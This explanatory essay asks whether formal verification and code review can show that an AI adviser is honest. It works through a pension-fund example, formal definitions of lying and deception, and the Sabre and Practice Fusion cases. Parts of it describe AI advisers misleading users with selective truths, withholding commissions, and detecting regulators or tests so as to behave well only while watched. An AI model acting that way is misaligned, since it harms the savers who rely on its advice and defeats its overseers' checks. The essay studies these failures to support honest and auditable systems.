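# Can AI advisers be proven honest? What code review and formal verification can establish

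## What would it mean to prove that an AI adviser is honest?

An AI adviser is an AI system that answers questions or recommends actions to people who will rely on what it says. They usually ask because they cannot check the answer themselves. The adviser's operator, the company or body that configures it and offers it to users, may gain more from some answers than from others. Computer scientists have long been able to read a program's code, and sometimes prove theorems about it, to find out what it does without relying on its owner's word. It is an open question how far these methods could show that an adviser tells people what it believes. The answer depends a good deal on which part of the adviser one examines and what one means by honest.

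### A pension adviser and its parts

Suppose a pension adviser can recommend either of two funds. Fund A charges 0.2% a year. Fund B charges 1.2% a year and pays the adviser's operator a commission. A saver invests 100,000 for 20 years, and both funds earn 5% a year before fees. After fees, Fund A grows at 4.8% a year to about 255,000 (100,000 × 1.048^20), and Fund B grows at 3.8% a year to about 211,000 (100,000 × 1.038^20). The extra percentage point in fees costs her more than 44,000 if she picks Fund B. If she picks it on the adviser's word, she will probably never find out about the loss, because she will see only Fund B's balance.

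Anyone who asks whether this adviser is honest has to settle what "this adviser" refers to. It has at least five parts, and any of them could tilt the advice towards B.

- Ordinary code, which programmers write, takes in the saver's question, gathers the material that the model needs and passes back the reply. A single line could sort the funds by commission before the model receives the list.
- The trained weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network turns input into output. Training sets these numbers; nobody writes them by hand. If the trainers rewarded conversations that ended in a sale of B, a leaning towards B could sit anywhere among them.
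- The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's question. "Present B as the usual choice for long-term savers" would be enough.
- The documents that the adviser looks up, such as fact sheets and fee tables, may be years old or may leave out B's fee.
- The machines may run something other than what the reviewer saw, for instance last month's weights or an edited prompt.

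A reviewer who clears one part has not yet learned anything about the other four. An auditor could read every line of the code and correctly report that commission plays no role in it, while the system prompt biases the advice. Checking each part separately may not be enough either. An instruction to "recommend the fund that suits the saver's goals" looks harmless, but it might produce sound advice with one set of weights and a consistent preference for B with another.

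### Honest, truthful, calibrated

People use "honest" for several properties that can come apart, and the pension adviser can have any one of them without the others.

An adviser is honest if it asserts only what it believes and does not try to create false beliefs by other means. Suppose an adviser estimates that Fund A will leave a saver better off than Fund B, but tells her that Fund B has beaten the average fund in its category over the past three years. Even if this is true, the answer is dishonest if the adviser picked that fact to make her conclude that B is the better fund.

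An adviser is truthful if it asserts only what is true, whatever it believes. The remark about the three-year record passes this test. If the adviser looks up an old fact sheet that gives B's fee as 0.1% and tells the saver that B is the cheaper of the two, its answer is false but honest, and a newer fact sheet would correct it.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. It can only be measured over many predictions, so a single statement such as "There is a 70% chance that fund A will be ahead in five years" is neither well nor badly calibrated. A well-calibrated adviser can still be dishonest. Suppose it compares ten pairs of funds and has worked out that the cheaper fund will do better in exactly seven of them, and which seven. If it gives the cheaper fund a 70% chance in every pair, it is perfectly calibrated but has withheld its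 knowledge of which fund will do better in each pair.

Proving that an adviser is truthful in general looks hopeless, because the proof would have to cover markets and tax law as well as the adviser. Proving honesty looks more manageable, because honesty concerns the relation between what a system believes and what it asserts. An honest adviser whose relevant beliefs are all correct will also be truthful. But a proof of honesty needs a definition of what it means for a set of weights to believe that fund A is better, and formal definitions of lying mostly take the speaker's beliefs as given.

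### What a proof covers

Code review means reading a system's source code and configuration to find out what it does. It works well for finding things someone put there deliberately, such as a line that ranks options by commission, but it depends on the reader's skill and patience. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. An operator who tests the adviser on a thousand imaginary savers learns how it treats those thousand but has to guess how it treats anyone else. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a machine, that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. The specification is an exact statement of the property to be proved. A successful proof can cover every input in the specification's range, including those nobody thought to test.

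Induction is the standard way to cover infinitely many cases with a finite argument. Suppose the pension adviser's code includes a small routine that projects balances one year at a time, and its programmers want to prove that, for any number of years, the projection for A is never below the projection for B. At year zero, both balances equal the sum invested. If A's balance is at least as large as B's at the end of some year, it will still be at least as large a year later, because the routine multiplies A's balance by 1.048 and B's by only 1.038. So the claim holds for year one, therefore for year two, and so on for every later year, and nobody has to run the routine to prove it.

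Even this small proof assumes that both funds earn the same return before fees, that the sum invested is not negative, and that rounding inside the computer does not change the result of the comparison. It also assumes that the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, works correctly, that the chips behave as their makers describe, and that no cosmic ray corrupts the result by flipping a stored bit. If one of these assumptions fails, the theorem is still true, but it may no longer apply to the machine advising the saver.

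Even when the assumptions hold, the program may not meet its specification, or the specification may not capture what people wanted.

One specification that looks reasonable for a pension adviser is that the program always recommends the fund with the lowest annual fee in the fee table. If the table lists fees in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), fund A's entry might be 20 and fund B's 120. If a careless programmer sorts these entries as text, "120" comes before "20" because "1" comes before "2", and the program recommends B. This is the first gap, and formal verification is very good at closing it. The attempted proof would fail at the comparison, and someone would fix that line.

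Now suppose the programmer repairs it and the proof succeeds. The operator then cuts B's annual fee to 0.1% and adds a 20% charge on leaving the fund. The table lists B as the cheaper fund, so the verified program recommends it, and the saver ends up with about 208,000. The program has done exactly what it was proved to do, and more work on the proof would not have helped her, because the fault was in the choice of what to prove.

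This second gap is probably the wider one for honesty. A machine could check that "every figure the adviser states matches the current fact sheet", but the misleading answer about B's three-year record passes that check. "The adviser never tries to mislead" is much closer to what the saver wants, but a proof checker can't test it until someone defines "tries" and "mislead" in terms of code, weights or text. Any useful specification will fall somewhere between these two and will leave something out. An operator who earns commission on B has a reason to look for the omission, so a loophole that would rarely matter by accident may matter a lot in practice.

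If a company announces that its adviser is "provably honest", the questions to ask are what exact statement its engineers proved, which parts of the system that statement covers, and what assumptions it depends on.

### Why anyone wants a proof

People mostly judge human advisers by reputation and results. In the pension case, the saver has to wait 20 years for a single result, and market swings make that result hard to interpret. For some other kinds of advice, usable results may never arrive.

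Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, described a larger version of this problem in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He expects advanced AI to become very good at questions that people now treat as matters of judgement, such as forecasting, foreign affairs and choosing between complicated financial products. In the shorter term, he worries about whether people will be able to trust such advice when they most need it, which may be early on, while they are deciding how to handle AI itself. He gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, how to regulate Google or OpenAI. If ChatGPT recommends a rule that strongly favours OpenAI, the person has reason to doubt the recommendation, even if it is correct.

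A good track record does little to remove that doubt. ChatGPT may have answered many chemistry questions correctly, but OpenAI has no stake in those answers. The regulation of OpenAI is one of the few subjects on which the company would gain from a bias, and the bias would be hard to detect because the effects of a bad rule appear late and are mixed with the effects of everything else that has happened in the meantime. Similarly, the pension adviser could be flawless on every question except the choice between A and B. Evidence about how the system works would help more than further correct answers about chemistry. Shulman thinks such evidence may be easier to get for AI than for people, because AI could be more transparent than humans, and people could then verify how it works "to one another or just to ourselves".

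His other main example concerns political leaders. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that many people would refuse to trust even an AI with an excellent record, much as people misjudge whom to trust today. Shulman answered that the important audience is the people who already hold power. He said top leaders in the United States or China can expect to have AIs that their ideological allies or subordinates have built, or at least audited and verified. These leaders want policies that work, and they can act on good advice without first convincing everyone else.

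He illustrates what this could be worth with the Covid-19 pandemic, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion of damage. A local official tempted to play down an outbreak could instead follow the adviser, and point to its advice if anyone blamed him later. A politician might hesitate to pay for vaccines before the trials are complete. Once everybody knew that the trusted adviser had recommended buying them, he could defend taking the risk more easily, and would look worse to voters if he refused.

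The last step in that story needs more than an audit by allies. Such an audit gives a leader a reason to trust the adviser but gives her opponents none, and pressure from voters works only if many of them trust it too. Shulman has a partial answer. He suggests that honest advisers from opposed camps would often agree on the facts, so a conservative who distrusts vaccines would hear much the same thing even from an AI that conservatives had built. He also thinks it would be enough if a small share of voters, perhaps 5%, took such advice seriously and changed their votes accordingly. If he is right, rival camps could reach agreement without a shared proof, each relying on its own auditors. That seems plausible for questions such as whether a vaccine works. It helps less when one side's auditors are poor, when the advisers share an error because they learned from the same data, or when both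 sides have to rely on the same system. In the last case, each side needs evidence it can check without trusting the other, perhaps through joint inspection. A machine-checked proof is attractive because either side can run the checker itself.

There would also be a market for proofs of honesty, including bad ones. Shulman points out that hardly anyone wants a service that openly promises to lie to them, and that even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, "truth". He infers that people would tend to choose honest AI if they could clearly tell which AI was honest, at least when they gave up nothing else by choosing it. But he also notes that people seem to prefer news that flatters their side. He can imagine products that reason normally about whether a piece of code will run but quite differently about their users' politics or religion, with some pretext to cover the difference.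 A certificate of honesty with a suitably narrow specification could serve as that pretext. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's grasp of the facts.

Around 2010, a participant in an online discussion about AI safety guessed that proving an AI honest would be considerably easier than proving it "friendly", meaning that its goals are good for humanity. The plan was to prove honesty first, keep the AI in a secure box, and then change its source code until it said the right sort of thing in conversation. The guess has some merit, because specifying friendliness requires writing down what is good for humanity, and specifying honesty requires much less. The plan is weaker. Every change to the code invalidates the proof until someone redoes it, and editing the code until the AI gives answers the developer likes may achieve little else.

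Another participant replied that honesty and conversation were anthropomorphic notions to apply to such a machine. This participant argued that people should want transparency, meaning that they know what the AI is doing and why, and that this might turn out simpler than honesty is in humans. A person who has to explain why she did something looks inward, finds disorganized thoughts, and gives an account that is probably wrong, whereas a cleanly designed AI could print out what had actually happened. The participant included a mock printout that pointed to a line number in the millions and to a neuron with a code for a name.

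Anyone who has an AI adviser's weights and inputs can already produce a complete record of the arithmetic behind an answer. But the record consists of billions of numbers, and none of them is labeled "A is the better fund". A proof of honesty would need either a way to find that belief in the record or a reason to think that finding it is unnecessary.

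## How can honesty be written as a property that can be checked?

A proof checker works on formulas, so someone has to turn "asserts only what it believes, and does not try to create false beliefs by other means" into a formula. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and their formulas classify different answers as dishonest. Five answers from the pension adviser, each to a saver who has asked which fund to choose, show the differences.

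- **Plain lie.** The adviser estimates that fund A will leave her better off, and says, "Fund B will leave you with more money."
- **Sincere mistake.** Relying on the old fact sheet, it says, "Fund B is the cheaper of the two."
- **Misleading truth.** It estimates that A is better and, to make her think otherwise, cites B's good three-year record.
- **Silence.** It describes both funds accurately and never mentions that its operator earns a commission on B.
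- **Claim without belief.** It says, "Fund B's manager will stay for the next ten years," and has no view on the matter either way.

### Logics of belief and lying

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, built a logic with three operators. Write a for the adviser and s for the saver. Then Bₐ p means that the adviser believes p, or more exactly that p holds in every state of the world that its beliefs leave open. Iₐ p means that the adviser intends p, and Cₐₛ p means that it communicates p to the saver. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", their main definition of a lie is:

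LIE(p) = Cₐₛ p ∧ Bₐ ¬p ∧ Iₐ Bₛ p

Under the formula, the adviser lies if it tells the saver that p, believes that p is false, and intends her to believe p. The plain lie fits all three parts, and would still fit if fund B did very well for 20 years and the claim came true, because the formula doesn't depend on whether p is true. The sincere mistake and the misleading truth fail the second part, since the adviser believes what it says. The claim about the manager also fails the second part, because the adviser doesn't believe it to be false. Silence fails the first part.

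Sakama and his co-authors have separate formulas for the last three. A claim without belief is "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt:

BS(p) = Cₐₛ p ∧ ¬Bₐ p ∧ ¬Bₐ ¬p

One of their examples is close to the pension case. A salesperson on commission praises the quality of products he knows nothing about. He wants the customer to believe him, so they add Iₐ Bₛ p and call this version intentional. A consultant who charges by the hour may only want to sound like an expert, and in that case they leave Iₐ Bₛ p out.

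Withholding information has this formula:

WI(p) = ¬Cₐₛ p ∧ Bₐ p ∧ Iₐ ¬Bₛ p

If p is "the operator earns a commission on B", the adviser believes p, does not say it, and intends the saver not to come to believe it. The intention is needed because the adviser also leaves out thousands of other things it believes. But a saver who later finds out about the commission will probably not care whether the adviser wanted to hide it. She will say it had a duty to tell her. Sakama and colleagues accept that such duties are what make withholding wrong, and say their logic cannot express them.

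The misleading truth is the most complicated. Let p be the remark about the three-year record and q the conclusion that B is the better fund. A half-truth then has three groups of conditions:

- Cₐₛ p ∧ Bₐ p ∧ Iₐ Bₛ p: the adviser says p, believes it, and wants the saver to believe it.
- ¬Bₐ Bₛ q ∧ Bₐ Bₛ (p → q): it doesn't think she believes q yet, but it does think she takes p to imply q.
- Bₐ ¬q ∧ ¬Cₐₛ ¬q ∧ Iₐ Bₛ q: it believes that q is false, keeps this to itself, and intends her to believe q.

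Checking the second group would require knowing what the adviser believes about the saver's reasoning as well as about funds.

Sakama and colleagues also prove that any statement a speaker wants the hearer to believe is either sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. Half-truths count as sincere, so an operator could prove that its adviser is always sincere in this sense even if the adviser uses well-chosen facts to steer every saver to B.

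The logician Hans van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, defines lying without reference to the speaker's intention. A speaker who announces p is truthful if she believes p (Bₐ p), lying if she believes p is false (Bₐ ¬p), and bluffing if she believes neither. His "truthful" corresponds to "honest" in section 1, so a sincere mistake counts as truthful. Leaving out intention makes checking much easier, since a transcript and a record of the speaker's beliefs would be enough. The drawback is that a joke counts as a lie, but that seems tolerable for a pension adviser.

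Van Ditmarsch also argues that a speaker can lie by failing to act when the protocol requires it, provided everyone knows the protocol. Philosophers, by contrast, often hold that an omission cannot be a lie. Suppose every saver knows that the adviser must announce any commission. Saying nothing then amounts to saying "there is no commission", so the omission that is otherwise hardest to judge can be checked like an ordinary statement by anyone with the transcript and the operator's accounts.

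Philosophers disagree about whether someone who asserts a statement without believing it either true or false is lying. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared logical definitions of lying with conditions from the philosophical literature, including that the liar believes the statement false (Bₐ ¬p). Only the definition by Sakama and his co-authors met them all. But the most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, requires only that the speaker not believe the statement (¬Bₐ p). An adviser that makes up the manager's plans, with no belief about them, counts as a liar only under this weaker condition. This case may be more common than the plain lie, since language models can produce a fluent sentence about almost anything.

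All these logics assume that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. An adviser with correct beliefs about both fees, the growth rate and the rules of compounding would therefore count as believing that A ends up ahead, even if it had never done the sum. If it skipped the sum out of laziness and recommended B, its recommendation would wrongly count as a lie.

### Inferring belief and intention from behaviour

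These logics take the adviser's beliefs as given, but Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed definitions that use only behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates these definitions and applies them to two small games. Each is a structural causal game, a diagram in which arrows connect chance events, the players' decisions and the players' payoffs. The chance events and the players' policies together determine everything else in the game.

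- An agent **believes** a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false.
- An agent **intends** an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. Roughly, if the outcome were going to happen anyway, the agent would not mind switching.
- A speaker **deceives** a hearer about a proposition if the speaker intentionally causes the hearer's decision, the hearer falsely believes the proposition, and the speaker does not believe it.

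In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which, but its opponent doesn't. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this and decides whether to attack, which he wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Suppose the opponent attacks only when he sees a retreat. A weak signaller that retreats gets 1 point, because the move suits it but brings on the attack. It defends instead, because escaping attack gets it 2 points.

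This is deception, because all three conditions hold. First, the opponent believes that the signaller is strong, because he holds back, as he would if he had seen its strength, and he would have attacked if he had seen its weakness. Second, the signaller intends him to hold back, because if he were certain to do so anyway, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points rather than defend and get 2. Third, the signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would have defended whatever it observed.

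By the same reasoning, the signaller does not believe that it is weak either. It acts the same way whatever it observes about its own strength, so on this definition it has no belief about its strength. An adviser that recommends B to everyone, whatever the fee table contains, would have no belief about which fund is better, at least as far as its recommendations show. It can still deceive, because the third condition requires only the absence of a belief.

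The second game is closer to financial advice. The speaker sees which of three options is right and reports to a hearer, who then bets on one. The speaker usually gains when the hearer bets correctly, but in one case out of ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The hearer still does best to follow the report, since it is right nine times in ten, so the speaker can exploit the tenth case without losing his trust. Sahbane and colleagues wrote an algorithm that compares the speaker's policy with a reference policy in every setting of a game and returns whether the speaker deceives in any of them. This game has only six settings (three right options, with or without the temptation), so the algorithm can check them all. Sahbane and colleagues warn that the algorithm might become intractable in larger problems, and a pension adviser's settings would include every saver and every way of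 wording a question.

This definition depends on what the hearer ends up believing, whatever wording led her to believe it, so it treats the plain lie and the misleading truth alike. It also covers silence if the adviser could have spoken, kept quiet to influence her choice, and left her thinking that nobody pays for a sale of B. The claim about the manager counts if it is false, the saver believes it, and the adviser made it to sway her. The sincere mistake doesn't count, provided the adviser would have spoken differently if the fact sheet had shown the true fee.

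However, under this definition a lie counts as deception only if it works. If the saver sees through the plain lie and buys A, the adviser has not deceived her. A system could repeatedly lie to sceptical customers and still pass, so a certificate based on this definition would depend on what sort of customers the certifier assumed. The intention clause is also still disputed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) criticises Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of intention for tying what an agent intends to the best possible outcome, even when the agent cannot influence whether that outcome occurs.

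### Setting a standard for truth instead

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, would rather not make standards depend on beliefs at all. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

"Honest" is narrower here than in section 1, because it allows misleading truths.

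They recommend that standards for AI require truthfulness rather than honesty, for four reasons. For many systems, it is unclear what believing something would mean. Honesty is also hard to verify. A developer who wanted room to lie could build a system whose workings nobody can interpret. Finally, a large system can produce a falsehood even if no part of it is dishonest, much as a company spokesperson may sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be untrue. In the pension adviser, one component might rank the funds by commission while another, which has no information about commissions, writes up the ranking as it received it.

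Their fourth reason is the most damaging to the idea of an honesty proof. If training rewards a system both for being honest and for saying something false, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. Suppose training rewards an adviser for honesty and for selling B, and the adviser comes to believe that B is the better fund. The formula states(S) ⇒ believes(S) then holds for everything the adviser says, but even a flawless proof of it would not stop the saver from losing her 44,000.

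Nobody knows every truth, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The plain lie is one because the adviser's own estimate contradicts it. Whether the sincere mistake is one depends on where the error came from. If the fund company published a wrong figure and there was no reason to doubt it, the adviser was not negligent. If the operator left an old fact sheet in the system, Evans and colleagues would hold the operator responsible. The claim about the manager fails this standard because it is far too confident, but a hedged version would pass.

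The standard doesn't cover misleading truths, and it always allows an AI system to stay silent. "Truthful AI" suggests that users ask follow-up questions, a method it calls truthfulness amplification. The saver could ask, "Does anyone earn a commission if I buy B?" or "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" The replies have to meet the same standard, and a refusal to reply ought to make her suspicious. This should work well for a saver who thinks to ask, but most people choosing a pension fund probably won't.

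Someone checking whether an adviser is truthful doesn't need to examine how it works, but does need to know about the funds it discusses. Fees are easy to check. Returns over the next 20 years aren't yet known, so evaluators can only judge whether the adviser's confidence was reasonable. Users must also trust the evaluators, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth. Two rivals who share an adviser because neither trusts the other may find it no easier to agree on an evaluator.

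The table shows how each definition treats the five answers, and what someone applying it would have to know.

| Definition | Plain lie | Sincere mistake | Misleading truth | Silence | Claim without belief | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (Sakama and colleagues) | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Beliefs, intent |
| Lie, bullshit, withholding or half-truth (the same authors) | Caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught if intended | Caught | Beliefs, intent, the adviser's model of the hearer |
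| Lying or bluffing (van Ditmarsch) | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught only under a known duty to speak | Caught | Beliefs |
| Deception in a causal game (Sahbane and colleagues) | Caught if believed | Not caught | Caught if it works | Caught if intended and it works | Caught if false, believed and intended | Behaviour in altered settings, intent, the hearer's responses, facts |
| Failure of honesty (Evans and colleagues) | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Beliefs |
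| Negligent falsehood (the same authors) | Caught | Caught if avoidable | Not caught | Not caught | Caught if overconfident | Facts, and what an AI system could have known |

Definitions of honesty that rule out true but misleading statements need a criterion of intent and some account of the hearer, the two things a checker is least likely to have.

### Does a language model believe anything?

Nearly every row of the table depends on beliefs, and some researchers doubt that language models have them in the required sense. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the old attempts to teach apes language, holds that a deceiver must pass on false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of how things are. Where no experiment can establish this, researchers should be careful with words like "deceive".

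*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes why it is often hard to establish what a model believes. A model's beliefs change easily with its context, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Suppose the system prompt tells the pension adviser that it works for a firm that considers B the best fund on the market. If the adviser then praises B, it may have changed its mind, be playing a part, or be lying. We can usually assume that a human salesman keeps his private opinion when his employer tells him which fund is best, but a language model may have no opinion apart from the one in its prompt.

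One reply is to adopt a less demanding, functional view of belief, on which an agent believes whatever best makes sense of its behaviour. A representational view would instead require some internal structure that reflects the proposition, such as a sentence in a language of thought. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes the functional view, and the causal-game definition of belief is a precise version of it. MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models, likewise treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie.

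A more radical approach is to define deception without reference to the system's beliefs or intentions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive if its signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, whatever goes on inside it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, checks the log of the agent's actions for evidence that its statements materially misled the user, and makes no claim about intent. It excuses a sincere mistake based on a corrupted source if the model had no reason to notice the corruption. It counts silence as concealment only if the withheld fact was known and material, and the user was left with a false understanding. Although "known" seems to imply a belief, a reviewer of the pension adviser could take it to mean only that the commission table was among the documents the adviser had opened.

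This seems good enough for judging an answer that the adviser has already given, but it is less useful for predicting the next one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model said something false. A model may repeat a misconception because its training text made the false sentence likely, or because its policy favours the sentence for being misleading. The pension adviser might praise B because it has read a lot of B's advertising, or because training rewarded sales of B. Both versions could produce the same transcript, but if given a correct fact sheet, the first would probably change its advice, while the second might look for another argument for B.

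A proof of honesty has to cover an adviser's future answers as well as its past ones. If beliefs and intentions are patterns in behaviour, the proof also has to cover what the adviser would do in situations that may never arise. "It believes A is better" means roughly that it would have acted differently had it observed that A was worse. "It was not trying to steer her" means that it would have had no reason to answer differently if her choice had already been settled. The more precise definition of an AI lie that Evans and colleagues give in a footnote also depends on hypothetical situations. It describes a falsehood that, across many similar situations, correlates closely with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts.

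Some of these situations are easy to create. A tester can raise A's fee to 3% and see whether the recommendation changes, or switch the commission from B to A. If the advice follows the commission and ignores the fees, that is strong evidence against the adviser's honesty. If the adviser still recommends B after the commission moves, the result is ambiguous. The commission may never have mattered, or training may have rewarded sales of B for so long that the weights now favour B by name, whatever the commission table contains. To tell which, the tester would want to know what adviser the same training would have produced if A had paid the commission, and the direct way to find out is to train a second model.

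Someone reading the adviser's source code can see which tables the program loads and what text it sends to the model. She can also work out what the ordinary code would have done with a different table, because every step is written down. But she can't tell from the line that calls the model how the reply would change with different fees, a different saver or different training.

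## What does reading an adviser's source code reveal?

Suppose an outside reviewer receives all the pension adviser's source code and configuration from its operator, and wants to know whether anything in them biases the advice towards fund B. He can't read the model itself, but he can read six relevant parts of the program around it: the rule that ranks the funds, the commission table, the system prompt, the routine that looks up documents, the filters on the model's replies, and the logging.

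### The pension adviser, file by file

The program ranks the funds before the model receives the list, so a reviewer would probably start there. Suppose he finds this rule:

score = suitability − 10 × fee + 0.5 × partner_level

Both funds suit the saver equally well, so each gets 80 points. Fund A loses 2 points for its 0.2% fee, and fund B loses 12 for its 1.2% fee. If partner_level is 0 for A and 30 for B, A scores 78 and B scores 83, so B ranks first. The word "commission" appears nowhere in the rule. To learn what partner_level means, the reviewer has to trace it back to where the program sets it, perhaps through several other files. If the value comes from the commission table, he has found the slant. Tracing it is tedious, but whether commissions affect the ranking has a definite answer, and for some programs a proof can settle it for every possible input.

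A more careful operator would delete the last term and give 15 points to any fund with "active management", which B has and A lacks. B still scores 83, but the score no longer depends on the commission table. The reviewer can see the bonus, work out that B needs more than 10 points to overtake A, and ask why the operator chose 15 rather than 5. But some investors think active management is worth paying for, and the line of code would look the same whether the operator agreed with them or just wanted to sell B.

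The commission table has innocent uses, such as sending invoices and telling savers what the operator earns, so the reviewer needs to know which routines read it. If only the invoicing routine does, the table can't affect the ranking, but the adviser may also lack the information it needs to disclose the commission. The table holds only what someone entered. If B's manager pays the operator's parent company a yearly "marketing contribution", the program may contain no record of it.

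The system prompt is in plain English, so even someone who can't program can object to an instruction like "Present B as the usual choice for long-term savers". But the file may hold only a template. The program might add a paragraph for savers with more than 50,000 to invest, or fetch the current wording from a database that the marketing department edits. So the reviewer has to read the code that assembles the prompt, and ask for the database and its edit history. A published prompt reduces some of this work if it is the one the operator uses.

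The lookup routine scores each passage in the document collection for relevance and passes the best few to the model. Suppose it passes five, and multiplies the score of anything labelled "partner content" by 1.5. A page comparing the two funds' fees scores 0.70, and five passages from B's brochures, which carry that label, score 0.50 each. The multiplier raises the brochure passages to 0.75, so they fill all five places. The model never receives the comparison, and may praise B while accurately reflecting the passages it was given. The multiplier is easy to spot, but even a neutral search can't return a fee comparison that nobody put in the collection, so the reviewer has to check the documents too.

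Operators have good reasons to filter replies, for example to remove promises of guaranteed returns. But a filter can also delete every sentence that contains the word "commission". The model might then disclose the commission to every saver who asks, and no saver would read the disclosure. Code review is strongest here, because the reviewer can establish the dishonesty without understanding anything about the model.

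The logging code determines whether anyone can later reconstruct why a saver got a particular answer. It needs to record the full prompt, the retrieved passages, the model's reply before filtering, and the model version. The code may also mark a conversation as a success when the saver buys B and send those marks to the people who train the next version. A reviewer who finds this has identified a possible source of bias towards B, even if he cannot find that bias in the weights.

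He should look in all of these files for branches that depend on who is asking. An adviser could detect a regulator's account, or a burst of near-identical questions, and recommend A until the test is over. Volkswagen's emissions scandal is a famous example. Analysis of the engine software explained how cars that polluted heavily on the road had passed official tests.

Eventually the reviewer reaches a line such as `reply = model.generate(prompt)` and can't follow the program any further. He still knows exactly what enters the model and what happens to the text that comes out. If the input never includes the commission, the model can't be responding to the commission's current level, though training may already have left a preference for B in the weights.

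### Sabre and the order of flights

The slanted ranking rule has a well-documented precedent. In the early 1980s, US travel agents booked flights through computer systems, most of which belonged to airlines. Agencies with 43% of the trade by revenue used the largest system, American Airlines' Sabre, according to *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a Seventh Circuit appeals court ruling on later rules for these systems. Each system also listed rival airlines' flights, because agents would have had little use for it otherwise.

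The court used a made-up example to explain how an owner could bias the display. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has one at 12:25. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to its competitors' flights, it ranks Frontier's as though it left at 12:30 and lists United's first. The screen had room for only eight flights, so biases like this could push a more convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only if he pressed a button. All the departure times on display were correct, so this was what the previous section called a misleading truth.

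Anyone reading a program like that would find the penalty, because the code has to state the number to add and how to identify each flight's airline. The code would not have shown how much the penalty was worth, because that depended on how often agents pressed the button. The Seventh Circuit thought the advantage looked small, yet it apparently brought the owners millions of dollars. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites a 1983 analysis for United, which found that United's revenue would rise by 13% if an agency installed its system instead of a rival airline's. This figure probably overstates the effect of bias alone, because it includes sales that United would have lost if the agency had installed a competitor's system. The code would not have recorded a motive either, but the motive was clear because the same company owned the system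 and the flights.

The slant became a public issue because the people it hurt could see the screens. Travel agents and airlines without their own systems complained to Congress. At Congress's request, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, began investigating with the Justice Department in 1982. The Board's final rule, issued on 27 July 1984, banned biased displays, except for bias against certain foreign airlines, and took effect that November.

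After the ban, competitors told Congress that bias continued, though the GAO did not examine how well the government was enforcing the rules. A regulator who bans penalties on named airlines also has to consider penalties on features that rivals' flights happen to share, which are the airline equivalent of the bonus for active management. The Transportation Department, which had taken over from the Board, noted in the Federal Register (1997) that it could use the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices to pursue ranking abuses outside the rule's wording. The current US rule, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), relies on disclosure. A system that favours particular airlines must state at the top of each set of results that the flights are not in neutral order. A pension adviser could carry a similar notice, and a reviewer could check for it in a few minutes.

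### Practice Fusion's alphabetical menu

Practice Fusion supplied doctors with software for patients' records, usually for free. It earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid for alerts in the software. One of these alerts concerned pain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true when it settled the case, describes how the alert worked and why it existed.

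The alert had three stages. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third told the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments that included short-acting and extended-release opioids. Extended-release opioids are the more dangerous of the two, and the alert's sponsor sold them.

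A reviewer reading the code would have seen the triggers and the menu. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which set out the criminal charges, notes that the menu presented all options equally and in alphabetical order, so "Opioid Therapy" came after "Biofeedback" and before "Surgical Procedure". This ranking rule seems innocent, and no line of code needed to refer to the sponsor or its money.

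The reviewer would have needed medical knowledge to see the problem. In guidelines published before the alert went live, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors who prescribed opioids to start with immediate-release ones. It advised reserving extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. The menu offered extended-release opioids for patients who had never taken an opioid, and for some whose pain was neither severe nor chronic. A doctor comparing the code with the guidelines could have found these departures, but a programmer checking whether the code worked as designed would probably have approved it.

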